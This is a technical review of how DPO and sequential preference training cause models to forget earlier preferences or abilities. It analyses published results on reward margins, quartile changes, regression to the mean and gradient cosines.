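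$$\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$$

where λ, between 0 and 1, sets the importance of DPO. For some datasets, the result of sequential training stays a fixed amount above the lowest possible value of this sum.

The proof uses a model with a single adjustable weight, one preference pair and one SFT example. DPO lowers the weight and SFT raises it. When both losses count equally, the combined loss is lowest at a weight of −5. Sequential training instead ends at zero or above. The further DPO lowers the weight, the larger the error is when SFT begins, so SFT raises the weight by more. The combined loss then stays more than 0.25 above its minimum.

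This proves that a lasting gap is possible, but not that ordinary datasets produce one. Fernando and colleagues built the two examples to conflict, so no method could fully satisfy both objectives. They also assume that training changes only how the model scores a fixed set of features.

Their remedy, ALRIGHT, chooses at random before each step whether to train on the preference data or the SFT data. Under the same assumptions, its gap shrinks towards zero as training continues. A second version, MAXRIGHT, picks whichever objective is further from its best achievable loss. Both methods use both datasets throughout training, so they work like replay and need all the data to remain available.

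Fernando and colleagues tested the methods on Llama 3 8B with LoRA, using Alpaca instructions for SFT and helpfulness and harmlessness pairs for DPO. Each cell in the table gives MMLU accuracy, followed by how often GPT-4 Turbo chose the model's response over a baseline response.

| Training method | More weight on SFT | Equal weight | More weight on DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One stage after the other | 73.2%, 57.2% | 72.8%, 65.6% | 72.7%, 59.4% |
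| Both losses at every step | 73.5%, 81.9% | 73.4%, 84.2% | 72.3%, 88.4% |
| ALRIGHT | 74.7%, 88.3% | 72.7%, 85.8% | 75.5%, 87.3% |
| MAXRIGHT | 72.4%, 86.6% | 73.4%, 86.1% | 74.2%, 83.8% |

The two alternating methods raised the win rate by 20 to 31 points over sequential training, so they helped the model keep what it had learned from preferences. On MMLU, a test of general knowledge, their effect ranged from a 2.8-point gain to a 0.8-point drop. Training on both losses at every step had similar benefits but took up to 58% longer, while alternating added little time.

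### What the reference model leaves unprotected

Fernando and colleagues also argue that a KL penalty can't prevent forgetting when the preference data differs from the earlier training data. In DPO, the penalty gives limited protection because the loss depends only on the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses in the dataset.

Suppose a model gives its usual response to a prompt 60% of the time, and the chosen and rejected responses 10% each. After training, the chosen response is still at 10% and the rejected one has fallen to 1%. The loss on this pair is the same whether the usual response stays at 60% or falls to 5% as unrelated responses replace it. Training on the pair can change the probability of the usual response through the shared weights, and the loss does not penalize that change.

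In *BAPO*, Lee, Jeong and colleagues (2024) adapted Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model that had already gone through SFT and DPO, to personal preferences. They used DPO with a form of LoRA to teach separate copies six styles, such as concise or friendly, and four subject preferences, such as academic or literary. As training widened the gap between chosen and rejected responses, Phi-3-mini's original responses to the same prompts became less likely.

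In one example, a user asks how much water to add to a melon to make a watermelon. The original model explains that this is impossible. After DPO on literary responses, the model has learned the style but no longer corrects the user's mistake. It recommends, in verse, a cup of water for every pound of melon.

Lee and colleagues added a term to the DPO loss that penalises the model if its original response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model:

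$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{anchor}}=\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

Here y_b is the original model's response to prompt x. The term is zero if that response has become more likely, so training can raise its probability without penalty. The method is called base-anchored preference optimisation (BAPO). With it, the model kept the correction about melons and still adopted the literary style.

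The table gives accuracy averaged over the six style preferences. The last row is from a test in which the model must favour the more honest of two responses.

| Test | Before | After DPO | After BAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social commonsense | 72.0% | 69.7% | 71.6% |
| Science questions | 79.8% | 78.5% | 81.0% |
| MMLU, humanities | 55.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| MMLU, social sciences | 62.7% | 65.7% | 66.1% |
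| Honesty | 80.3% | 76.0% | 80.6% |

The average losses from DPO were small, and some scores rose, but the effects varied widely depending on which style the training rewarded. After DPO, the social-science scores had a standard deviation of 8.4 points across the six styles. Training for concise answers lowered the humanities score far more than training for friendly ones did. Training for friendly answers considerably reduced honesty, while training for academic ones improved it.

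BAPO helped a second model, Gemma-2B, much less. After training on the style preferences, the model's average score for helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty fell from 67.4% to 63.9% with DPO and to 64.2% with BAPO. The anchor may also be unhelpful when the new preference requires the model to abandon its original answer, as harmlessness training often does.

RLHF calculates its KL penalty on responses that the current model generates, so the penalty can cover responses outside the preference pairs. Lee and colleagues are therefore not quite right to say that it misses the same cases as the KL penalty in DPO. However, neither penalty directly covers prompts outside the training data. A model could stay close to the reference on requests for advice and still change its answers to science questions.

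### Between SFT and reinforcement learning

DPO usually trains on a fixed set of responses, often from other models or people. If on-policy reinforcement learning protects old abilities because it trains on fresh responses, DPO should cause forgetting more like SFT does. The SimPO result supports this, but it covers one model and one task. SimPO also lacks DPO's reference model, and its wrong answers came from an external model.

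DPO might still cause less forgetting than SFT, because it only has to widen the gap between two responses. But likelihood displacement can move the model far from its original responses.

DPO lowered average scores by a few points at most in Lee and colleagues' experiments, while SFT lowered them by 5.6 to 38.5 points on the 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in Chen and colleagues' experiments. These results don't establish that DPO is safer, because the models, data, tests and learning rates all differed. The exact preference-training objective also matters. When Lee and colleagues trained on the same subject preferences with IPO, which also uses fixed pairs, the average science score fell from 79.8% to 24.8%, compared with a fall to 78.5% with DPO.

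To compare SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning fairly, researchers would train copies of one model with each method until all had learned the new task equally well, then test them on the same earlier abilities. They would also need to vary the source of the preference pairs. DPO can use on-policy data if the current model keeps generating new responses for people or a reward model to compare. Pairs collected once from the starting model would probably protect earlier abilities less, since SFT on answers collected that way still caused severe forgetting.

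## Training on two preference objectives in turn

Bhandari and colleagues ran DPO on one objective and then on another, without replay, in eight sequences. To measure the effect on the first preference, they scored the same held-out preference pairs before and after the second stage. This is a more direct test for uniform degradation than comparing average benchmark scores.

### Four datasets, each in both orders

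Bhandari and colleagues started every sequence from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They call it the base model, though Meta had already put it through SFT and preference training. At each stage, they trained the model for one epoch using DPO and LoRA, with β set to 0.3. They report a single random seed.

| Dataset | Objectives | Training pairs per objective | Steps per stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Up to 9,000 | About 281 |
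| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity and coherence | 2,229 and 1,878 | About 69 and 58 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness and harmlessness | Up to 9,000 | About 281 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following and honesty | 7,000 | 875 |

Bai and colleagues released their comparisons as HH-RLHF. Its two halves share fewer than 1% of their prompts, and Bhandari and colleagues found no pair that had opposite labels in the two halves. In PKU-SafeRLHF, annotators ranked responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and many of the harmlessness pairs compare a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. *HelpSteer2* (2024) contains responses rated from 0 to 4 on several attributes. Bhandari and colleagues paired responses to the same prompt whose ratings on one attribute differed by at least one point. For *UltraFeedback* (2023), GPT-4 rated four answers to each prompt on one aspect at a time.

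The second stage uses the model produced by the first as its reference model. *sDPO* (Kim et al., 2024) gives two reasons for updating the reference. First, DPO trains the model to widen the gap between the chosen and rejected responses beyond the reference's gap, so a better-trained reference raises the gap the model is trained to exceed. Second, the model should be identical to its reference when training starts. When Kim and colleagues started the second stage from the original model but kept the newer reference, the initial loss was much higher.

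For evaluation, Bhandari and colleagues always use the base model as the reference, which keeps margins from different stages comparable.

### The first preference after the second stage

The table gives the average reward margin and the accuracy on the first objective, before and after training on the second. Accuracy is the share of held-out pairs in which the gap between the chosen and rejected responses has widened since the base model, so the base model scores 50% by definition. A score of 66% means that the gap widened in 66% of pairs, not that the model prefers the chosen response in 66% of them.

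| First objective, then second | Margin before | Margin after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 0.925 | 0.707 | 67.0% | 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.731 | 0.228 | 66.1% | 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 4.048 | 3.776 | 86.1% | 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 0.925 | 0.720 | 66.0% | 57.0% |
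| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 14.071 | 16.930 | 95.6% | 95.9% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 0.622 | 1.230 | 67.3% | 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 8.195 | 15.114 | 85.1% | 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 5.331 | 13.114 | 82.4% | 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, harmlessness training removed 68.8% of the helpfulness margin, while helpfulness training removed 23.6% of the harmlessness margin. These percentages are shares of the small change the first stage made to an already helpful assistant, so the model did not lose two-thirds of its helpfulness. Harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF held at about 95.9%, and both UltraFeedback objectives improved.

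On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average margin for helpfulness doubled while accuracy fell by almost 10 points. The average can rise even when the margin shrinks for most pairs, if it grows a great deal for a few. Bhandari and colleagues take the fall in accuracy as the clearer evidence of damage.

With 1,000 test pairs, each accuracy figure has a sampling error of about 1.5 points. That doesn't include differences between training runs, which Kirouane and Petrocheilos found to be roughly twice as large as sampling error in their LoRA experiments. DPO results may vary less between runs. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) repeated whole training sequences with three seeds, and DPO varied less than SFT in all three models. The falls of about 10 points are therefore probably real, but the fall of 5.6 points is less certain.

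### The same training on a model with nothing to forget

Bhandari and colleagues tested both objectives after every stage. Their results therefore also show what each second objective does to the base model, which has not been through the first stage. They do not make this comparison themselves, but their published figures allow it:

| Old objective | New objective | Change in old margin, base model | Change in old margin, after learning it |
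|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF helpful | Harmless | −0.508 | −0.503 |
| HH-RLHF harmless | Helpful | −0.362 | −0.218 |
| HelpSteer2 verbosity | Coherence | −0.363 | −0.273 |
| HelpSteer2 coherence | Verbosity | −0.005 | −0.205 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF harmless | Helpful | +1.318 | +2.859 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF helpful | Harmless | +0.761 | +0.608 |
| UltraFeedback instructions | Honesty | +6.152 | +6.919 |
| UltraFeedback honesty | Instructions | +7.471 | +7.783 |

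The two changes have the same sign in all eight rows, although −0.005 is too close to zero to be strong evidence. In six rows, their sizes differ by no more than about 40%. Harmlessness training lowered the helpfulness margin by almost exactly the same amount whether or not the model had first trained on helpfulness. This looks more like a conflict between the two datasets, which affects any model trained on the second, than a loss of something the model had learned.

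A formula from Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Preference Optimization*, helps to explain this. They derive the ideal result of a second stage that uses the first stage's model as its reference. Their formula includes a term to protect the first preference. Without that term, it describes ordinary DPO run twice:

$$\pi_2(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_1(y\mid x)\,e^{R_2(x,y)/\beta}\;\propto\;\pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{(R_1(x,y)+R_2(x,y))/\beta}$$

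Here π₀ is the starting model, π₁ and π₂ are the models after each stage, and R₁ and R₂ are the rewards implied by the two sets of preferences. The rewards add, so the order of the stages doesn't affect the final model. The second stage changes the reward margin of a preference pair from the first stage by the difference in R₂ between its two responses, regardless of what the model learned in the first stage. Real training stops well short of this ideal, so the formula is only a guide.

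The final models do fit it fairly well. Harmlessness accuracy on HH-RLHF ended at 61.4% when harmlessness was trained first and 59.7% when it was trained last, the reverse of what forgetting would produce. Across all four datasets, the order changed the final accuracy on an objective by at most 3.8 points. *Shapley-based Data Valuation for LLM Alignment via Sequential Preference Optimization* (2025) similarly reports that, for DPO on models with 135 million and 500 million parameters, changing the order of the data sources made about as much difference as retraining did.

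Adding up rewards can also explain why helpfulness on PKU-SafeRLHF lost accuracy while its average margin rose. In the base model, harmlessness training raised the average helpfulness margin by 0.761 but improved only 51.4% of the pairs, so it must have moved many pairs in each direction. Suppose helpfulness training raises a pair's margin by 0.6, and harmlessness training then moves it by 5 in either direction. The direction of the larger change determines whether the pair counts as improved. A weakly learned preference can therefore lose accuracy even if the new training does not generally oppose it.

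Bhandari and colleagues attribute the stability of harmlessness on PKU-SafeRLHF to its strong training signal. Comparison with the base model suggests another reason. Training on helpfulness alone raised harmlessness accuracy to 73.5%, more than the 67.3% it achieved on helpfulness itself. The second stage, which trained helpfulness, was also improving harmlessness, so the experiment could not test whether a strong preference withstands training that works against it.

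### Gains and losses among individual pairs

Bhandari and colleagues also tracked each held-out pair, using the policy margin per token instead of the reward margin. They sorted the pairs into quartiles by their margin after the first stage, from those on which the model favoured the chosen response least, or favoured the rejected one, to those on which it favoured the chosen response most. They then averaged the change in margin during the second stage within each quartile.

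In their tables a positive number is a loss. The signs below are reversed, so that a minus sign means a loss.

| First objective, then second | Pairs that gained | Bottom quartile | Second | Third | Top quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | 47.5% | −0.025 | −0.024 | +0.005 | −0.009 |
| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | 39.3% | 0.000 | −0.044 | −0.030 | −0.093 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 60.9% | −0.011 | +0.005 | +0.016 | +0.083 |
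| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | 43.1% | +0.035 | +0.007 | −0.007 | −0.019 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | 71.8% | +0.032 | +0.055 | +0.084 | +0.151 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | 51.3% | +0.017 | 0.000 | +0.015 | +0.064 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | 80.8% | +0.106 | +0.104 | +0.240 | +0.805 |
| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | 78.3% | +0.019 | +0.048 | +0.234 | +1.027 |

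In every sequence, some preference pairs gained and others lost. Bhandari and colleagues conclude that later training acts selectively. It damages the model's most confident preferences in some settings, such as helpfulness on HH-RLHF, and reinforces them in others.

Training on a single objective also produces a mixture of gains and losses. After the first stage of helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, about a third of the held-out helpfulness pairs had moved the wrong way. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) likewise tracks HH-RLHF pairs that switch between the right and wrong order within a single DPO run. A fair measure of the second objective's effect on individual pairs would compare it with the effect of an equally long second stage on the first objective.

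A "confident" pair, meaning one in the top quartile of policy margin, can have gained nothing from the first stage, because the margin includes any preference the base model already had.

### Regression to the mean

When items are sorted by a first measurement and then measured again, the top group's average can fall even if the items themselves haven't changed. Chiolero, Paradis and colleagues (2013), in *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, describe trials in which blood-pressure drugs seemed to work best for patients with the highest initial readings. The pattern disappeared under more suitable statistical methods. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* (2025) explains that an extreme first reading often contains an extreme error, which is unlikely to occur again. The next reading therefore tends to be closer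 to the average, an effect called regression to the mean.

Goldsmith, Kitago and colleagues (2022), in *Arguments for the biological and predictive relevance of the proportional recovery rule*, a study of recovery after strokes, give the correlation between a starting value x and the later change y − x:

$$\operatorname{cor}(x,\,y-x)=\frac{\sqrt{k}\,\rho-1}{\sqrt{1+k-2\sqrt{k}\,\rho}}$$

Here ρ is the correlation between the first and second values, and k is the variance of the second divided by that of the first. If ρ is 0.9 and the variance stays the same (k = 1), the correlation between the first value and the change is −0.22, so high values tend to fall. If the variance grows by half (k = 1.5), the correlation is +0.19, so high values tend to rise.

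Bhandari and colleagues do not discuss regression to the mean, so how far it applies to their results can only be inferred. A given checkpoint always assigns the same margins to fixed text, but training is partly random. A different batch order in the first stage would have raised some pairs' margins and lowered others'. The top quartile contains a disproportionate number of pairs whose margins were raised by chance, so its average margin will fall if the second stage erases those chance gains. If the second stage preserves them and only adds new random changes, the margins will spread out and the top quartile's average would not be expected to fall.

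If the margins follow a bell curve, keep the same spread and correlate at 0.9 across the two stages, regression to the mean would make the top quartile do worse than the bottom one by about a quarter of a standard deviation. For helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the gap was 0.093. Regression to the mean could explain all of it if the standard deviation were about 0.37 per token, but Bhandari and colleagues do not report the spread.

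Only one other sequence of the eight fits this explanation, coherence followed by verbosity, in which the bottom half gained, the top half lost and the average hardly moved. In the remaining six, the top quartile did better than the bottom one, so regression to the mean can't be the main cause in every sequence. But the two sequences it fits are the ones in which the top quartile lost the most, and they are the main evidence for the claim that later training can weaken confident preferences in particular.

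One remedy Chiolero and colleagues describe is to measure the starting point twice. For DPO, that would mean repeating the first stage with another seed, sorting the pairs by their margins in one run, and measuring the change in the other. A loss that still appeared in the top quartile would not be due to chance in a single run.

### Scaling and overlapping labels

The UltraFeedback results show the opposite pattern. The top quartile gained 0.805 per token in one training order and 1.027 in the other, far more than the bottom quartile. Chiolero and colleagues call this "fan spread", where values that start high rise most and the differences between items grow.

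If every reward margin were multiplied by the same factor, the reverse of equal shrinkage, the confident pairs would gain the most in absolute terms without being singled out. The accuracy figures fit this explanation, because accuracy depends on the signs of the margins, which scaling doesn't change. In the second stage, the average reward margin for instruction-following grew by a factor of 1.8, while accuracy rose by only 2.7 points.

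Scaling alone may not explain these results, because it would make negative margins more negative, yet the bottom quartile gained slightly in both orders. Scaling combined with a rise shared by all the margins would fit better. To check this, Bhandari and colleagues would need to report each quartile's starting margin as well as its change.

The two objectives may be nearly the same preference under two names, which would explain the gains that the paper describes as positive transfer between compatible objectives. The model did at least as well on each objective after training on the other as it did after training on that objective itself. It scored 84.3% on honesty after training on instruction-following alone, compared with 82.4% after training on honesty. It scored 85.8% on instruction-following after training on honesty, compared with 85.1% after training on instruction-following.

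GPT-4 judged every aspect of the same answers, which makes this likely. *Which Objectives Need a Dial?* (2026) found correlations of 0.81 to 0.88 between the scores for three pairs of UltraFeedback objectives. It also suggests that GPT-4's scores follow the length of an answer more closely than the human scores in the first HelpSteer dataset do. If both labels tend to favour longer answers, a model can improve on both by learning to write longer answers.

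In that case the second stage is close to a second pass through the same training, and moving the reference has a large effect. After instruction-following training, the average honesty pair already had a reward margin of 7.471. DPO weights each pair by the sigmoid of minus its reward margin. If the reference had stayed at the base model, a pair with that margin would have had a weight of about 0.0006, and the second stage would barely have trained on it. Moving the reference reset the margin to zero, which raised the weight back to 0.5. This reset therefore contributed to the near-doubling of margins, along with any compatibility between honesty and following instructions.

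UltraFeedback also had three times as many training steps per stage as HH-RLHF and more than twelve times as many as HelpSteer2, so its larger changes can't be attributed only to how compatible its objectives are. Bhandari and colleagues don't say whether a pair held out for one objective could appear in the training data for the other. Such overlap could substantially affect the results. Kim and colleagues found that training on UltraFeedback pairs raised their model's average gap between the chosen and rejected log-probabilities on those pairs from −25 to +84.

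### Summing or averaging over tokens

For HelpSteer2, the average reward margin for verbosity fell during coherence training, but the average policy margin rose and 60.9% of pairs gained. When coherence came first, its reward margin fell by 0.205 while its policy margin was practically unchanged (+0.004).

This could not happen if both measures used the same log-probabilities. The reference is fixed, so it cancels when one reward margin is subtracted from another, and the change in the reward margin would be exactly 0.3 times the change in the policy margin. For instruction-following on UltraFeedback, that would give about 0.09 instead of the reported 6.919. The reward margins must therefore sum over the tokens in a response, as their definition implies, although an appendix describes the evaluation as averaging over tokens.

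Length then affects the result, because the chosen response in a verbosity pair is usually the longer one. Suppose it has 300 tokens and the rejected response has 100. During coherence training, the log-probability of each token falls by 0.02 in the chosen response and by 0.03 in the rejected one:

| Response | Tokens | Change per token | Change in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 300 | −0.02 | −6 |
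| Rejected | 100 | −0.03 | −3 |
| Gap | | +0.01 | −3 |

The gap in total log-probability between the two responses falls by 3, which lowers the reward margin by 0.9 and looks like forgetting. The gap in average log-probability per token rises by 0.01, which looks like a small improvement. DPO often makes both responses less likely, and a similar drop on every token lowers the longer response's total more. This alone could explain the apparent loss of verbosity.

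Both measures are valid. The sum of the token log-probabilities determines how likely the model is to produce the whole response, and it is what DPO trains. The average removes the direct effect of length but also hides a real change in how likely the model is to give long answers. For this dataset, the evidence does not show whether the model forgot the first objective.

The coherence labels may also be weak. The average coherence score in *HelpSteer2* is 3.63 out of 4, so many pairs probably compare a fully coherent answer with one that is only slightly worse.

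### What the models write

All of these results come from scoring fixed responses, and Bhandari and colleagues did not have their models write any answers. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) points out that a lower DPO loss does not guarantee better answers. Likelihood displacement is one way the loss can fall without the answers improving.

Where researchers have judged generated answers, the second objective often does more damage. *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* (2026) compares DPO on one objective with DPO on two in sequence, using UltraFeedback and PKU's safety data:

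| DPO training | Harmless answers | Win rate for helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness only | 90.4% | 35.9% |
| Helpfulness only | 38.5% | 77.2% |
| Harmlessness, then helpfulness | 56.5% | 72.3% |
| Helpfulness, then harmlessness | 75.1% | 62.4% |

Helpfulness training cut the share of harmless answers from 90.4% to 56.5%. The earlier harmlessness training still had some effect, since a model trained only on helpfulness gave harmless answers just 38.5% of the time. But the order of training mattered far more than it did for the margins Bhandari and colleagues measured, with the share of harmless answers 18.5 percentage points higher when harmlessness came last. Simply adding the rewards therefore does not describe this case well. The two studies also differ in their models, data and amounts of training, so the use of generated answers may explain only part of the difference in results.

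Lou and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on helpfulness and then on harmlessness, using a version of PKU-SafeRLHF that they had altered to include harmless but unhelpful refusals. After one pass through the harmlessness data, the model had lost enough helpfulness for users to notice, refusing 62.5% of 200 safe questions. After five passes, it still refused 46.0%. A model trained with their own method refused none. The method uses the first stage's reward to give more weight to new preference pairs where the two preferences agree and less to pairs where they conflict.

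They chose this dataset to make the conflict severe, so the refusal rates can't be used to predict the effect of ordinary data. The rates do show that helpfulness can collapse in generated answers after only one pass. Bhandari and colleagues found that forgetting on HH-RLHF was partial, but they measured how their model ranks existing answers. The answers it generates could have changed by more or by less.

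### Which versions of uniform degradation remain

The UltraFeedback results contradict the broadest claim, that a second stage of DPO weakens whatever preference was trained before it. Both measures rose in both orders, which counts against the claim even if the second stage was only more of the same training. Where the first preference did decline, as on HH-RLHF, the results support the three narrower versions of the claim to different degrees.

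Harmlessness training did not reduce the margin of every helpfulness pair by the same amount, since 39.3% of the pairs gained margin. The expected drop in margin could still be the same for every pair, with random variation in the training run raising or lowering each pair's margin. Together with regression to the mean, that could produce the quartile results.

Two results are inconsistent with all reward margins shrinking by the same proportion. First, accuracy fell from 66.1% to 55.4%, whereas such shrinkage would have moved each pair part of the way back to the base model without changing any signs, leaving accuracy the same. Second, harmlessness training lowered the base model's average helpfulness margin by 0.508, even though its reward margins all start at zero and so cannot shrink. Proportional shrinkage of the policy margin is harder to rule out. If it had occurred, pairs with larger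 starting margins should have lost steadily more. The second quartile lost slightly more than the third, but the difference is small enough to be noise.

Equal risk, in which every correctly ordered pair is equally likely to be reversed, remains untested because Bhandari and colleagues report only average changes. Testing it would require counting the pairs whose policy margin fell below zero, grouped by their starting margin.

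Training with more seeds would show whether the same pairs lose margin in every run. If they do, the looser version of equal subtraction also fails. If different pairs lose margin each time, most of the selectivity is noise.

A longer first stage would show more clearly whether harmlessness training subtracts a fixed amount from the helpfulness margin or shrinks it by a fixed proportion. One pass through HH-RLHF raised the average margin to only 0.731. If further helpfulness training raised it to 3 and harmlessness training still lowered it by about 0.5, the loss would not depend on how much the model had learned. If the margin fell by about 2, the loss would be closer to a fixed proportion. Bhandari and colleagues could run this test with the data they already have.

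Joint training would show how much of the loss comes from training in sequence. If a model trained on both halves of HH-RLHF at once also ended near 56% on helpfulness and 60% on harmlessness, the decline would come from combining the two preferences, not from forgetting. Results from existing comparisons are mixed. Kim and colleagues trained a 10.7-billion-parameter model on two general preference datasets, and its average over four benchmarks was 74.3 when they trained in stages and 72.7 when they pooled the data. Lou and colleagues compared both approaches with their own method on helpfulness questions. In the 7-billion-parameter model, pooling lost 87.3% of comparisons with their method, while plain sequential DPO lost 81.5%. In the 13-billion-parameter model, pooling lost only 59.9%, while sequential DPO again lost 81.5%. However, their pooling was not neutral, because the labels put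 harmlessness first whenever the two preferences disagreed.

Researchers should also have the models write answers after each stage and judge those answers on both objectives. Scores on fixed pairs can't distinguish a model that still gives useful advice from one that has begun refusing safe questions, since either could have a helpfulness margin of 0.228.

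## Whether opposing gradients explain the loss of earlier preferences

One explanation for the loss of helpfulness after harmlessness training is that the two objectives push the weights in opposite directions. To first order, a small training step on new pairs lowers an old margin when the gradients of the old and new margins point in opposing directions. Bhandari and colleagues looked for opposing gradients during the second stage of DPO and found almost none. They conclude that drift or differences in the strength of the training signal are more likely causes.

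Conflict and drift overlap as explanations, because any small step that lowers the margin on an earlier preference must have a component against that margin's gradient. Under conflict, this component comes from the second objective itself and recurs from batch to batch. Drift can mean random variation between batches, or movement so far from the starting point that the original gradients no longer predict the result. For example, if an old margin equals 1 − w² and w starts at 0, the gradient is zero, but moving w by 0.5 in either direction lowers the margin to 0.75. Signal strength is compatible with conflict as an explanation, since a stronger signal makes the same opposition lower the margin more.

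### The measured angles

Bhandari and colleagues measured the cosine of the angle between the gradients of the old and new objectives' losses at intervals during the second stage. They computed the old objective's gradient on a fixed batch of its pairs. A cosine of −1 would mean that the two gradients were directly opposed. They took five to eight measurements per run, all restricted to the LoRA weights.

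They also treated all the LoRA adapter weights as one long vector and compared it before and after the second stage. The table gives the size of the change as a fraction of the vector's length after the first stage, and the cosine between the first-stage vector and the change.

| First objective, then second | Gradient cosine | Adapter movement | Adapter cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.004 | 9.19% | −0.007 |
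| HH-RLHF: helpful, then harmless | −0.007 | 9.14% | −0.007 |
| HelpSteer2: verbosity, then coherence | 0.000 | 4.54% | −0.002 |
| HelpSteer2: coherence, then verbosity | −0.002 | 5.12% | −0.002 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: harmless, then helpful | −0.003 | 9.31% | −0.001 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF: helpful, then harmless | +0.028 | 9.09% | +0.004 |
| UltraFeedback: instructions, then honesty | +0.004 | 16.12% | +0.002 |
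| UltraFeedback: honesty, then instructions | −0.001 | 16.02% | +0.001 |

All the angles are close to 90°, so Bhandari and colleagues describe the second stage as moving sideways instead of reversing the first. They call this evidence suggestive because it covers only the LoRA weights and one reference batch per run.

In the UltraFeedback rows, the second stage greatly increased the first objective's margin, so the two objectives must have reinforced each other. Yet the cosines between their gradients were close to zero (+0.004 and −0.001), so this measure could also miss conflict between objectives.

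The published margins allow a rough check, which Bhandari and colleagues do not make. Under plain gradient steps, the change in the old margin divided by the change in the new margin equals the cosine between the two gradients multiplied by the ratio of their lengths, old to new. When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by 0.503 and the harmlessness margin rose by 0.971, a ratio of −0.52. If the gradients were equal in length, the cosine would have to be about −0.5, not −0.007, to produce that ratio.

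Unequal gradient lengths are an unlikely explanation. To fit the measured cosines, the helpfulness gradient would have to be about 74 times as long as the harmlessness gradient in one training order, and the harmlessness gradient about 69 times as long as the helpfulness gradient in the other. The first-order rule is not exact over a whole run, but a mismatch this large suggests that the measured cosines are much too small to explain the loss.

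### Noise, accumulation and averages

Small batches are a likely reason. A batch gradient estimates the average gradient over all the training data. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei explain in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training* (2018) that the estimate from a very small batch is mostly noise. They measure this with the noise scale ν, the total variance of single-example gradients divided by the squared length of the average gradient. The noise scale grew during training as the loss fell.

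Wei, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *To Critic Or Not To Critic*, a study of reinforcement learning, give an approximate formula for how noise reduces the cosine between a batch gradient and the true one. The same reasoning extends to two noisy gradients from independent batches of sizes B_old and B_new:

$$\text{measured cosine}\approx\frac{\text{true cosine}}{\sqrt{(1+\nu_{\text{old}}/B_{\text{old}})(1+\nu_{\text{new}}/B_{\text{new}})}}$$

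Suppose both noise scales are 1,000 pairs and both batches contain 32 pairs. A true cosine of −0.2 would then appear as −0.006. With batches of 8, a true cosine of +0.5 would appear as +0.004. These values resemble the HH-RLHF and UltraFeedback results, but nobody has measured the noise scales for these runs.

Bhandari and colleagues trained on 32 pairs per step, or 8 for UltraFeedback, and processed them in groups of 4 or 2. The recorded gradient may cover only some of those groups. Memory limits determined the size of the reference batch, but the paper does not report that size. Averaging five to eight cosine similarities does not correct for noise in the gradients, because the noise has already pulled each one toward zero.

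An angle near 90° is also hard to interpret without knowing what chance would produce. *Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (2018) shows that the cosine between random vectors quickly approaches zero as the number of dimensions grows. Its typical size is 1 divided by the square root of that number, which Han and colleagues use as a baseline for their own cosines. For about 84 million LoRA weights, this gives 0.0001, so a cosine of −0.007 is roughly 64 times the chance level in size. But real gradients vary mainly along far fewer directions. If they varied along 20,000, chance alone would typically produce a cosine of that size.

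Small but consistent opposition can also add up. Suppose each of 281 steps has length 1 and a cosine of −0.007 with a fixed old gradient, while the rest of each step points in a random direction. The opposing parts add up to about −2, while the random parts partly cancel, so the total movement has a length of about 17. Its cosine with the old gradient is therefore −0.12, even though the opposition in any single step was too small to notice.

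The average inner product over a batch can also be zero when gradients conflict on individual pairs, because a new step may strengthen some old pairs and weaken others equally. Such conflict could explain why margins rise for some pairs and fall for others, but not why the average helpfulness margin fell.

Training with Adam would complicate the analysis further, because the weights would not move exactly along the measured gradient. Wei and colleagues note that the cosine between a step and the true gradient can be used to rank plain gradient steps by their progress, but not steps that an optimiser redirects by design.

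### Better baselines

A more informative test would compare the cosine between gradients from different objectives with the cosine between gradients from the same objective. In *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning*, Elich, Kirchdorfer and colleagues (2023) made a similar comparison for networks that learn several image tasks at once. They measured the angle between gradients for two tasks on one image, and for two images on one task. On street scenes, the variation between tasks fell entirely within the variation between images. On photographs of faces, the reverse was mostly true. Gradients therefore also conflicted within a single task, although their lengths differed more between tasks than between images.

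*AIM* (2026), which concerns making an image-reading language model forget selected material, reports that gradients from different images agreed strongly within the "forget" group and within the "retain" group. The average cosine between gradients from the two groups was about −0.12. The strong agreement within each group provides a baseline that makes this small negative value much easier to interpret.

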